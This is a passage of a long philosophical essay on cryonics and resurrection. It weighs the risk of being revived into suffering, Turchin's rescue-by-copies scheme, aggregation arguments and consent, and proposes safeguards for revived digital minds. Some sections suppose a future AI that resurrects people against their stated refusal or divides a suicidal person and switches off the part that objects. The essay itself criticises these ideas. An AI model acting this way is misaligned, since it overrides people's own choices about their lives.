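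The participant has a point, since anyone who lets tiny probabilities of huge outcomes govern their decisions can be persuaded to do almost anything. But a cut-off at 0.1% gives odd results. Ten different kinds of trap with a 0.05% chance each would add up to about 0.5%, yet someone using the cut-off would ignore all ten if they considered them one at a time. The cut-off would also apply to good outcomes. Someone who thought revival itself had a one in 5,000 chance of working would have to ignore that chance too, and would have no reason to pay for preservation.

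In *Low Probability Gambles*, the economist David Friedman reasons that if cryonics membership was worth its price, it can also be worth going upstairs to fetch the medallion that identifies him as a member, even though it will almost certainly make no difference on any particular day. He compares this to putting on a seat belt, which takes little effort and guards against an unlikely accident. People who accept this reasoning about the benefits of cryonics should, to be consistent, apply it to the dangers too. But the most effective precaution against being revived into suffering is cremation, which removes any chance of a second life.

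Yudkowsky gives a different reply in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He accepts that a person might wake up in a dystopia that would not allow them to die, but calls such possibilities "exotic" and thinks they are too unlikely to counterbalance the good ones. But as the sum shows, a trap that is bad enough can outweigh a good life even if it is far less likely. Yudkowsky would be right if traps were less likely than one in 10,000, or if the likely ones were fairly short, but calling them exotic does not establish either.

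In *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?*, the LessWrong user lukeprog considered the same possibilities but decided against signing up. In lukeprog's model, everyone is dead in most futures, a tiny fraction of futures are better than that, and another tiny fraction are worse. lukeprog could not tell which fraction was larger, or in which a preserved person was more likely to be revived. Even if cryonics were free and required only a ten-question form, lukeprog would ask for cremation. Reading the Stoics had left lukeprog less afraid of death than most people seem to be, but still very afraid of a bad future with no escape. lukeprog accepted that someone with the opposite fears might reasonably sign up.

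Both decisions are consistent with the arithmetic. In effect, lukeprog gives the trap a very large negative value but has no firm estimate of its probability. That probability depends partly on who would resurrect people and why. If the substitution argument is right, slavery or torture is less likely for most patients, but the argument does much less to rule out a company that revives its customers in good faith and then won't let them leave.

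### Whether the living run the same risk

In the post that opened the discussion, Synaptic argues that people who never sign up for cryonics could also meet with outcomes worse than death, or have others prolong their lives against their wishes. A cruel regime could come to power next year, and someone with a severe brain injury or advanced dementia might be unable to end their life when it did. Hardly anyone thinks this risk makes ordinary life a bad bet, so perhaps people should also accept it in cryonic storage.

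However, preserved people are exposed to this risk for much longer. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that a permanent regime of this kind takes over and mistreats everyone it can reach, including people in storage. Someone with 40 years left to live faces a risk of about 0.04%. If that person then spends 300 years in storage, the total rises to about 0.34%, more than eight times as much. Living for 1,000 years after revival would add roughly another percentage point.

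This calculation assumes that the regime never falls and that it revives the dead. A more ordinary tyranny might fall without ever reviving them. Storage can also protect people from some dangers that the living face. Someone frozen in 1900, kept safe and revived in 2000 would have missed two world wars.

Each year a living person is exposed to these dangers is also a year of life, usually one they are glad to have, whereas the 300 years in storage bring only a chance of revival at the end. So someone can consistently think that life is well worth its risks and that preservation is not.

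### Instructions to destroy the brain

Synaptic suggested in the same post that clients leave instructions to destroy their brains if a bad enough future approached. With the figures in the sum, the instructions would only have to prevent four out of five traps for the person to break even, as long as they never led to the destruction of anyone who would have had a good life.

Besides a sudden takeover or a new law, participants in the discussion raised several other ways the instructions might fail. The organisation might misunderstand the client's wishes. Vague instructions could make corruption easier, as vague laws do, for instance if staff wanted an excuse to stop paying for storage. After thousands of years, people might no longer be able to read the language of the instructions. After weighing misreading and corruption against the benefits, one participant was about 65% sure that more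 precise instructions would be worth having.

In the worst futures, the people in control would not care what the client had wanted, so instructions can help only if somebody sympathetic carries them out before those people take over. An Alcor member replying in *annabelle's shortform*, a recent LessWrong thread, wrote that cryonics companies are "not enormously competent", and would trust one with such a request only after getting to know an employee and hearing them promise to take responsibility for it. This might work for a few decades, but after 300 years the employee would be dead or cryopreserved too.

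Instructions can also destroy people who would have had good lives. One participant in Synaptic's discussion objected that the clients could not give informed consent, because they had only a vague idea of the future they were refusing. Another imagined a world that had been through a nuclear war but in which everybody had become telekinetic. A client who had asked for destruction in the event of nuclear war could not have taken that into account. Suppose the instructions prevent 90% of traps but also destroy 10% of the people who would have had good lives. The expected value is then 0.045 − 0.025, or +0.02. If the instructions prevent only half the traps, the expected value is 0.045 − 0.125, or −0.08, and the client should still choose cremation.

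Another suggestion was for clients to ask for delay instead of death. If conditions are bad, the staff keep the client in storage until conditions improve. If they never improve, the client will probably be forgotten and never wake. This way, a temporary disaster doesn't deprive the client of a good future. But a hostile group could still find the stored brain, so the request protects the client only from people who respect it.

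A list of visible disasters, such as dictatorship or war, would not have helped the person in Story's virtual world, since the society around them might be peaceful, prosperous and generally humane. Instructions about how to be revived might be more useful. According to the Alcor member, patients normally tell their organisation whether they would accept uploading or want their body back, and how reliable the technology should be before anyone uses it on them. A patient could refuse uploading, or accept it only with a guaranteed right to end the new life. A company acting in good faith would probably follow such an instruction. For patients who mainly fear being trapped by well-meaning people, this may be better protection than an order to destroy the brain.

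### Turchin on refusing resurrection

Turchin argues that refusing resurrection could make a person's prospects worse. A kind resurrector would respect the refusal, but a hostile AI would ignore it. So if a woman refuses because she fears an evil AI, only an evil AI might still resurrect her.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Kind resurrectors would bring her back in 90 of them, a hostile AI would in 10, and she would stay dead in the other 900. If she is willing to come back, 10% of her awakenings are hostile. If she refuses, only the ten hostile awakenings remain, so the hostile share rises to 100%. Turchin is referring to this share when he writes that she "paradoxically only increases her chances" of ending up in the hands of the evil AI.

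But there are ten hostile awakenings in both cases, and her refusal has added 90 futures in which she feels nothing. She could see this as an increase in danger only by ignoring the futures in which she stays dead. Counting that way implies, strangely, that someone certain to face one terrible awakening could improve their prospects by adding a thousand slightly less terrible ones, because the average would rise.

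Turchin's practical advice does not depend on this way of counting. If refusing has no effect on hostile resurrectors, the woman loses 90 good lives and avoids no bad ones, so she should not refuse. But if refusing would prevent even one hostile awakening, that would be worth more than all 90 good lives, given a value of +1 for a good life and −500 for a hostile one.

Cremation, unlike a stated wish not to be revived, would stop a hostile AI that took its victims from cryonics facilities, because the brain would no longer exist. Turchin's argument therefore requires the AI to have another way of bringing the woman back, either from records or by generating possible minds until it produced hers. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin says that deleting one's digital traces offers no protection if an evil AI recreates all possible beings. For someone who doubts that this is feasible, cremation remains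 an effective way to avoid hostile revival.

Turchin also suggests that a kind AI should work out what the person would have wanted if they had known how refusing affected their chances, rather than take such refusals literally. A refusal would then not keep kind resurrectors away either. An AI that believed it was doing someone a favour could bring them back even if they had thought the matter through and still wanted to stay dead.

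### Copies made to rescue the tortured

Turchin's other argument is that kind AIs could rescue people from hostile ones without reaching them. It relies on people being unsure which copy of themselves they are. Suppose someone makes a hundred identical copies of a man and puts each in a closed box, and 99 of the boxes are red on the outside and one is green. Each copy should think there is a 99% chance that his box is red, if he reasons as though he were a random member of the group. Philosophers call this rule the self-sampling assumption.

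Turchin applies it to a victim whom a hostile AI is torturing in a simulation. Somewhere else, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of the victim's next moment of experience, in which the victim remembers the agony but no longer feels it. Only one of the victim's 1,001 continuations is still in pain, so under the self-sampling assumption, the victim should expect about a 99.9% chance of being free in the next moment. The benevolent AI then gives each rescued copy a life that gets steadily happier. When the hostile AI produces another moment of torture, the benevolent one repeats the procedure. Turchin thinks even one copy each time would be enough, because after ten steps the victim would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being tortured.

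The benevolent AI cannot observe the victims, so it has to generate every mind that might be suffering. No single universe contains enough computing power for this. Turchin therefore supposes that benevolent AIs in many universes share the work without communicating, each choosing its part at random.

The scheme depends on several assumptions. Everything possible must exist somewhere. The pattern view of identity must be true, so that a copy with no physical connection to the victim is still a continuation of the victim. The chance of finding oneself in a given place must depend on the number of copies there, or on something else that a powerful AI can increase. And benevolent AIs must greatly outnumber hostile ones, which Turchin thinks likely because hostile ones would arise only from rare mistakes, such as a reversed sign in a benevolent AI's goals.

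Turchin points out that most people are not in agony now, which he takes as evidence that hostile AIs do not dominate. If 99% of all observers were in some kind of hell, it would be surprising to find oneself outside it. This is reasonable evidence that most observers are not in hell, but hardly any evidence against a small minority being there, and a chance of 0.05% was enough to make resurrection a bad bet.

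Turchin argues that the danger and the cure rest on almost the same assumptions, so anyone who has reason to fear the danger also has reason to hope for the cure. This may be true of torture in distant universes, but it is not true of cryonics. A researcher who repaired and restarted a patient's own brain could make the patient suffer even if there were only one universe and copies were always different people, and under those conditions Turchin's cure would not work.

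An earlier version of the idea, the forum post *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, drew strong objections. In that version, the benevolent AI would start by copying the moment of agony, multiplying the suffering a thousandfold to relieve it. Turchin accepted the criticism and changed the procedure so that the copies start one moment later, when the pain has stopped.

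That change does not answer the more basic objection that the hostile AI would still torture the copies, and every moment of pain would still occur. As one commenter put it, "The person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." Another said that in the victim's place they would take no comfort from the happiness of people who had once been just like them. A third saw no reason to prefer the scheme to creating happy people who had never suffered. Turchin agreed that the number of suffering moments would not fall, but replied that each would now have an immediate way out.

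Whether that is an escape depends on what the victim can expect to experience. A victim who accepted Turchin's reasoning would expect the pain to stop within a second. A thousand people would then remember being the victim and feel enormous relief, while the one in the hostile simulation would remember expecting the same relief and still be in pain. On the pattern view, all of them are equally continuations of the victim, so most of the victim's futures would be good but one would be as bad as before.

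Turchin says the plan could also go wrong if the benevolent AIs had a mistaken idea of happiness, or if they lost. A hostile AI could also spend all the resources of its universe on torturing one randomly chosen person, which might be more than the others could outweigh. Turchin still thinks a victim unsure about the philosophy could reasonably put the chance of rescue at 10% to 50%. If someone deciding about preservation used 50% and assumed that rescue would cancel all the harm of the trap, the expected value in the original sum would rise from −0.20 to −0.075.

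## Whether resurrecting the dead would be good if some of them suffered

A resurrector would be choosing for many people at once, unlike someone considering preservation, who has one life to think about. Even if nobody involved were cruel or wanted slaves or research subjects, and the only aim were to give the dead another life, the resurrector could expect some of those resurrected to suffer. The resurrector would have to decide how much suffering to risk, and whether the same effort would do more good for somebody else.

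### Living through history again

Resurrecting people by simulating history would make them repeat their first lives, whereas repairing or scanning a preserved brain would not. Until modern times nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so an accurate simulation would kill billions of children a second time. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that advanced civilisations might all prohibit such simulations because of the suffering inside them. Bostrom adds that, from our present point of view, it is not clear that creating a human race would be wrong.

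A forum essay, *very accurate ancestor simulation*, proposes measuring the Earth's particles and calculating backwards to recover everyone who has died. It suggests that the suffering of the past doesn't matter because it has already happened. This would be a good argument if simulating the past added no new suffering, but Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, simulating the Irish famine would cause another million people to starve.

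The essay also suggests running the simulation in reverse, so that the resurrector recovers each person at the end of their life, when their suffering is over. This would work for the last person to die, but to reach somebody who died in 1900, the computer would have to run back through the lives of everyone who died later, unless it could jump straight to 1900. Nobody knows whether a mind would feel pain if a computer calculated its states in reverse order.

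In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell replies that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do, and adds that evolution selects against those who would. The second point weakens the first, because if evolution makes people prefer to exist however bad their lives are, that preference is poor evidence that their lives are good.

Cannell's other reply is that the suffering is finite and a joyful afterlife could follow it. This is more persuasive, because the person who relives the pain also receives the reward. Someone who suffered for 40 years and then lived happily for 10,000 would have spent about 0.4% of that time suffering. But the reward justifies the pain only if the resurrector had no gentler way to bring that person back.

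### Skipping the worst moments

Turchin proposes a gentler method, in which the AI would switch off a simulated person's experience whenever their pain rose above a threshold, estimate how the pain would have changed their mind, and continue from there. He would set the threshold at a level most people never reach, such as the pain of burning to death, so that the gaps would not affect most people's identity. But a threshold that high would leave most suffering in place, which might include hunger, bereavement and years of depression.

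With a lower threshold, the AI would have to work out more of each life without running it. Turchin points out that an AI able to do this accurately would not need to simulate history at all. The resurrector therefore has to accept either more suffering or a revived mind that matches the original less closely. In Turchin's view, anyone who wants an exact copy of themselves has to relive all the suffering of their life, and not everybody would agree to that, even with paradise at the end.

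Turchin gives the example of a person who lies awake with toothache and then decides whether to pay for an implant. No record of the decision survives. The AI could simulate the night to find out what the person chose, or skip the night and pick an answer at random. One such guess would hardly matter, but 20 guesses between two options each would allow about a million possible versions of the person, only one of whom made all the original choices. Turchin hopes that other branches of reality would produce the other versions, as with John Smith and John Simpson. If there are no other branches, the resurrected person will almost certainly have made some different decisions from the one who died.

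Whether the resurrected person is still the same person depends on how much the AI's errors matter. An AI resurrecting a woman whose son drowned when she was thirty might skip the worst month of her grief and give her the memories and habits that the month would have left. If it estimates them correctly, she cannot tell that anything is missing, so she passes Turchin's test for being the same person. Her memory of the grief is also accurate, because the original woman did feel it. If the AI estimates them badly, she may be colder or more cheerful than the woman who died, and her husband might notice before she did. The estimates are likely to be worst for the experiences that change people most.

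The AI might also be unable to remove the pain without changing anything else. If Chalmers is right that any system with the brain's fine-grained causal structure has the same experiences, the AI would have to use a cruder model of the brain during the skipped month, which would make its estimates less accurate.

### Versions that come out wrong

Reconstruction can also damage the mind. MakoYass, a commenter Turchin quotes, objects that filling the gaps in a mind at random would mostly produce people who could never have lived. Their memories would contradict one another, their personalities would not fit their experiences, and they would have skills they had never practised. Turchin proposes making the random choices in a simulated life instead of in the finished mind. For example, if nobody knows a man's surname, the AI picks one at random and he grows up with it. His memories and personality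 should then fit together, but the AI has to simulate his life, including any suffering. He may still not be much like the man who died.

Even a mind that perfectly matched the original could suffer, because the simulation in Turchin's proposal records each mind at the moment of death, when many people are in pain, terrified or severely demented. To give a man with dementia a good life, the resurrector would have to repair his mind or restore an earlier version, which might not remember his grandchildren.

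Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how developers might make a human emulation by trial and error. Their fictional company starts in 2080 with an average of thousands of brain scans. The emulation, Emma, goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before it becomes coherent. Bradley and Saad do not present this as a typical case, and a resurrector with a good scan of one brain would have a much better starting point. But someone working only from records might have to adjust a general model until its behaviour looked right, as Emma's makers did.

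Even a mind that matched the original could have trouble with its new body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some researchers worry that moving an emulation into a generic body could make its learned abilities useless. A pianist, for example, might find that her hands no longer did what her brain expected. Others think a reasonably good body would be enough, because the emulated brain could adapt as living brains do.

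The resurrector would also have to decide what to do with failed versions. If the thousandth attempt succeeds, 999 damaged people may already have existed. Deleting them would end their suffering, but according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some proponents of brain emulation believe that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination would be a death. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the state of today's most advanced AI systems so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. They think it might be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the cost of running the systems on this. A resurrector could store failed versions in the same way.

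### Why not make new people instead

Turchin states the objection that resurrection would use a lot of resources, cause extra suffering and produce people who needed long rehabilitation. On this view, it would be more efficient to create new, healthy people who had never been through a famine or a war.

The objection is strongest on an impersonal view, where only the amount of welfare matters, not whose it is. If a civilisation already supports as many people as its resources allow, a revived medieval peasant takes the place of somebody new, who might have been happier.

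Suppose a resurrector can either revive a million dead people or create a million new ones. A hundred of the revived people would suffer severely, but only ten of the new ones would, because new people are easier to make well. If a good life is worth +1 and a severely bad life is worth −500, the figure used for the trap in the individual's sum, reviving the dead produces 999,900 − 50,000 = 949,900 units of welfare, while creating new people produces 999,990 − 5,000 = 994,990. On the impersonal view, the resurrector should therefore create new people.

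Someone who thought the dead had a special claim could give extra weight to both their happiness and their suffering. The table shows how much extra weight would make the two options equal.

| Value of each severely bad life | Total if the dead return | Total with new people | Extra weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 989,900 | 998,990 | 0.9% |
| −500 | 949,900 | 994,990 | 4.7% |
| −5,000 | 499,900 | 949,990 | 90% |
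| −10,000 | −100 | 899,990 | no weight is enough |

In the first two rows, even a slight preference for the dead is enough to favour reviving them. In the last row, reviving them does more harm than good, and giving their welfare more weight makes the result worse.

Many people reject the impersonal view more thoroughly. They think creating a miserable person wrongs that person, but failing to create a happy one wrongs nobody, because nobody exists to complain. On this view, the 999,990 happy new people add nothing to the case for creating them and the ten miserable ones count against it, for a total of −5,000. If the dead can still benefit from being alive again, reviving them is clearly better than creating new people.

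Two people can matter equally even if others owe more to one of them. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist, but note that parents may still owe more to their own child than to a stranger's. The dead might have a similar claim on their relatives and on the society they helped to build. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that past generations should receive some consideration when humanity shares out the wealth that advanced AI could create, for example more than 1% of its total allocation. They mention building more or less accurate replicas of the dead as one way to benefit them.

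All such claims depend on whether the reconstructed mind is the dead person. If it is not, making it fulfils no duty to revive them, though it might honour their wishes. It creates a new person who begins life with someone else's griefs. Under the pattern view, the dead have a stronger case. Cannell thinks the case comes in degrees, because people value particular relatives and friends above strangers. On this view, a rough likeness of a dead friend is worth more than a randomly chosen new person, and a close likeness is worth more still. But this values the dead by how much the living want them, so someone nobody remembers would have little claim, although her life would matter just as much to her.

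### Fedorov's duty to the dead

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov believed that humanity's "common task" was to use science to bring back everyone who had ever lived. He thought the dead had a claim to resurrection even if nobody missed them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he held that one citizen or comrade could replace another, but that nobody could replace a loved relative. For him, remembering the dead with pride was not enough, because a memory is not the person, and loving one's ancestors properly meant working to resurrect them.

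*Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) connects this duty with the great droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov objected to later generations enjoying the benefits of progress while accepting earlier deaths as necessary for it, an attitude he called "generational egoism". Making new, happy people while leaving the dead in their graves would be an extreme case of it.

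Besides drawing on Fedorov, Turchin points out that society looks after disabled and terminally ill people even though it could create healthy children for less money. Most people would be appalled if a hospital stopped treating a dying woman to pay for two babies. So perhaps the lower cost of creating new people is no reason to abandon the dead either.

Comparing the dead to hospital patients works best for cryonics patients, if they can recover. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as an emulation to waking from a coma, and few people would let a coma patient die to make room for a newborn. The comparison is weaker for someone who died in 1400 and whose brain no longer exists. The dead also feel nothing while they wait, unlike a neglected hospital patient. And doctors may withhold a treatment that would leave the patient in agony.

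Turchin also argues that reviving one person leads to reviving everyone. A woman who came back alone would be lonely and would have the same duty towards her own parents, who would have a duty towards theirs. Repeating the argument eventually brings in every human who has ever lived, and perhaps animals too. However, each earlier generation has left fewer traces, so the resurrector would have to accept more damaged minds or more guesswork. A daughter's duty to her mother may not justify exposing her to that risk.

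Fedorov would not have been satisfied with a good average result. He preferred a salvation that included everyone to one in which the righteous watched sinners suffer forever. If the duty to resurrect is owed to each dead person separately, someone who revives a million people and leaves a hundred of them in misery has failed in that duty to the hundred.

### Whether good lives can make up for terrible ones

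The total of 949,900 depends on the assumption that the happiness of some people can outweigh the misery of others. Philosophers call this kind of adding up aggregation, and the case for it starts from the thought that every person's life matters. Refusing to revive anyone would protect a hundred people from suffering but deny 999,900 people good lives. If nobody knew who would suffer, each of the million would face a one in 10,000 chance of suffering. With the value of −500, each could still expect a benefit of about 0.95, so they would all have a selfish reason to accept.

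Common attitudes to having children partly support this reasoning. Out of a million babies born this year, more than a hundred will probably suffer terribly at some point, yet most people do not conclude that having children is wrong. But parents have little control over those risks, while a resurrector would design the procedure and decide when to use it.

The best-known objection to aggregation is that it treats separate people as if they were parts of one person. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that someone sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". A man who relives a famine and then enjoys 10,000 happy years is compensated for his suffering, but each of the hundred gets only a terrible life, and other people's happiness does not make up for it. Utilitarians reply that the people who would benefit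 are also individuals with only one life, and that nobody can reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off.

Some philosophers doubt that happiness can cancel suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *on purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes Clark Wolf's view that pleasure is truly valuable but is not the opposite of pain in the way that credit is the opposite of debt. On that view, it is a mistake to score good lives as +1 and bad ones as −500.

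In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how two plausible claims lead to the stronger conclusion that no number of good lives could outweigh a large enough number of tortured ones. The first claim is that enough tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good ones. Mogensen also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

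These assumptions imply that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives, then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. No number of tortured lives would then be worse than every number of slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim.

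For the million revived people, the second claim implies that some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps a billion, would outweigh the 999,900 good ones. But one tortured life is worse than a billion slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs all the good ones. If the suffering is severe enough to count as torture, reviving the million would make the world worse even with one victim instead of a hundred.

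Mogensen does not ask readers to accept this conclusion, which seems to imply that human extinction would be an improvement, since some future people will almost certainly have tortured lives. But anyone who avoids it by rejecting the first claim may have to say that a vast number of lives that are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of constant agony. Rejecting the second means saying that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Mogensen finds it much harder to avoid the conclusion by rejecting the other assumptions.

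The threshold at which suffering becomes too bad to outweigh is also hard to set. A very high threshold would allow the resurrector to accept enormous amounts of suffering just below it, while one low enough to include a broken hip would rule out almost all resurrections, as well as having children.

Many people's distrust of aggregation comes from Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a beautiful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Mogensen thinks readers side with those who leave the city because the citizens are using the child, not because readers believe that no amount of happiness could outweigh the child's pain. If that is right, it matters how people are resurrected. The hundred people who suffer after a failed repair are harmed by an attempt to help them. A simulated history is much closer to Omelas, even if a starving family in it later reaches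 a happy afterlife, because the resurrector uses the family's pain to obtain accurate versions of their neighbours.

The resurrector may have options other than reviving all million people now or never reviving any of them. If the hundred who would suffer are the patients with the worst brain damage, the resurrector can leave them in storage and revive the rest. If nobody can tell who they are, more research might help, and people in storage would not notice the delay. Suppose 50 years of research would cut the number of victims from a hundred to ten, but each year of waiting brings a 0.1% chance of losing everyone. The chance of losing them all over the 50 years is about 4.9%, and waiting slightly lowers the expected total welfare, from 949,900 to about 946,400. Someone who only adds up welfare should therefore narrowly prefer to revive them now. Someone who gives even a little extra weight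 to severe suffering should wait, as should anyone who can halve the annual risk.

### People who never agreed

Cryonics patients have at least asked for another life. Almost everybody else who has died left no instructions, because they never thought they might need to. Doctors treat unconscious strangers on the assumption that most people want to live, and a resurrector might reason the same way. But an accident victim wakes up in a familiar world, often with relatives nearby. A resurrector would find it harder to guess whether a nun who died in 1400, expecting heaven, would want to wake up in a computer.

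The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki surveyed US adults about a much more modest kind of resurrection, as reported in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024). They read about a company offering to create a digital version of a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident. If she had consented, 58% found this acceptable, compared with 3% if she had refused. About 59% did not want it done to themselves. Iwasaki suggests an opt-in rule, under which a company would need the dead person's consent.

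These answers are about avatars built from someone's digital traces, which may feel nothing. People might be more willing to come back if they would really be alive, or they might be more frightened of it. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat silence as consent. A strict opt-in rule would prevent unwanted resurrections, but it would exclude nearly everyone who died before the idea existed, including those who would have been glad to return.

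A resurrector could wake people and ask whether they want to be alive. Someone who said no could then die again, after perhaps a few days of unwanted life. This seems defensible for people who left no instructions, provided that the resurrector lets them recover from the shock before asking and then accepts their answer. It would be wrong for people who had refused resurrection, because waking them is what they asked others not to do. Predicting a person's answer with a detailed model of them would not avoid the problem if the model was conscious.

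Turchin suggests checking each mind's settings before starting it, and not running any mind that would rather stay dead. In a simulated history, the AI would replace these people with characters who have no inner life. This brings back the trade-off between suffering and fidelity, although it seems respectful. If a man's wife would rather stay dead, the AI would need to imitate her convincingly through 40 years of marriage, and a crude imitation would make the reconstruction of the husband less accurate.

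In a different context, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a contented digital actor could play someone in pain, as human actors do, unless it did so by creating a model of the character that itself suffered. The AI might therefore be able to use an actor in place of the wife instead of resurrecting her. But if the performance required a complete working model of her mind, the AI would still have resurrected her.

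Turchin's suggestion for people who killed themselves or grew tired of life is more worrying. In most cases, Turchin expects a future AI to solve the problem that made them want to die, such as humiliation or intense pain. In extreme cases, the AI would divide the person in two, keep the part that wanted to live and switch off the part that did not. The surviving part would presumably be grateful, but only because the AI had removed the part that objected. Bostrom and Shulman warn against engineering consent in this way, and say we should try to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

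### What a resurrector would have to guarantee

A right to end their lives would make more difference to the hundred than any other protection. Their lives were worth −500 each because the misery lasted for 500,000 years. If each died after one year instead, their combined loss would shrink from 50,000 units to 0.1. Even if a year of misery were a thousand times as bad as a good year is good, the loss would be only 100 units.

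A person stored as a file could be restored after dying, so death may not permanently end their suffering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Without the ban, a company could let an unhappy resident die and then restore them from an earlier backup. The right might conflict with storing damaged minds for later repair. A patient who wants to wait for a cure should be able to, but one who wants every copy destroyed has good reason not to trust whoever will own the file in 200 years.

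Some of the hundred would be too confused to ask for anything. They would need a guardian with the authority to pause their minds, and the guardian should not work for the organisation that revived them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes minimum standards for the design of digital minds. These minds would have to be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they wanted to leave. A resurrected human could normally do all of this, so the standards would mainly forbid resurrectors from taking those abilities away.

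Limits on copying would keep a mistake made in reviving one person from being repeated in many copies. If a revived woman has an undetected pain disorder, every copy of her has it too. Bostrom and Shulman want society to regulate the creation of digital minds so that nobody makes minds whose lives will not be good enough, and they note that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. Copying also raises political problems. In Live Science, Sandberg asks how to allocate votes if people can stuff ballot boxes with copies of themselves, and whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property. A simple rule would be to run one copy of each resurrected person, and to make more only if that person agreed after living in the new world for some time.

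Somebody independent would have to check that the resurrector kept these promises. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like child protection services, with the power to inspect privately owned computers. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that examines everything, reports any crime and then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. But inspectors cannot examine a computer they do not know about, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

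These protections would also have to last as long as the people they protected. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions came as often as they have in the past, but on the faster timescale of digital minds, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them in a normal human lifespan. A resurrector that could guarantee good treatment for only 50 years should at least tell the people it revives, so they can decide whether to stay beyond that.
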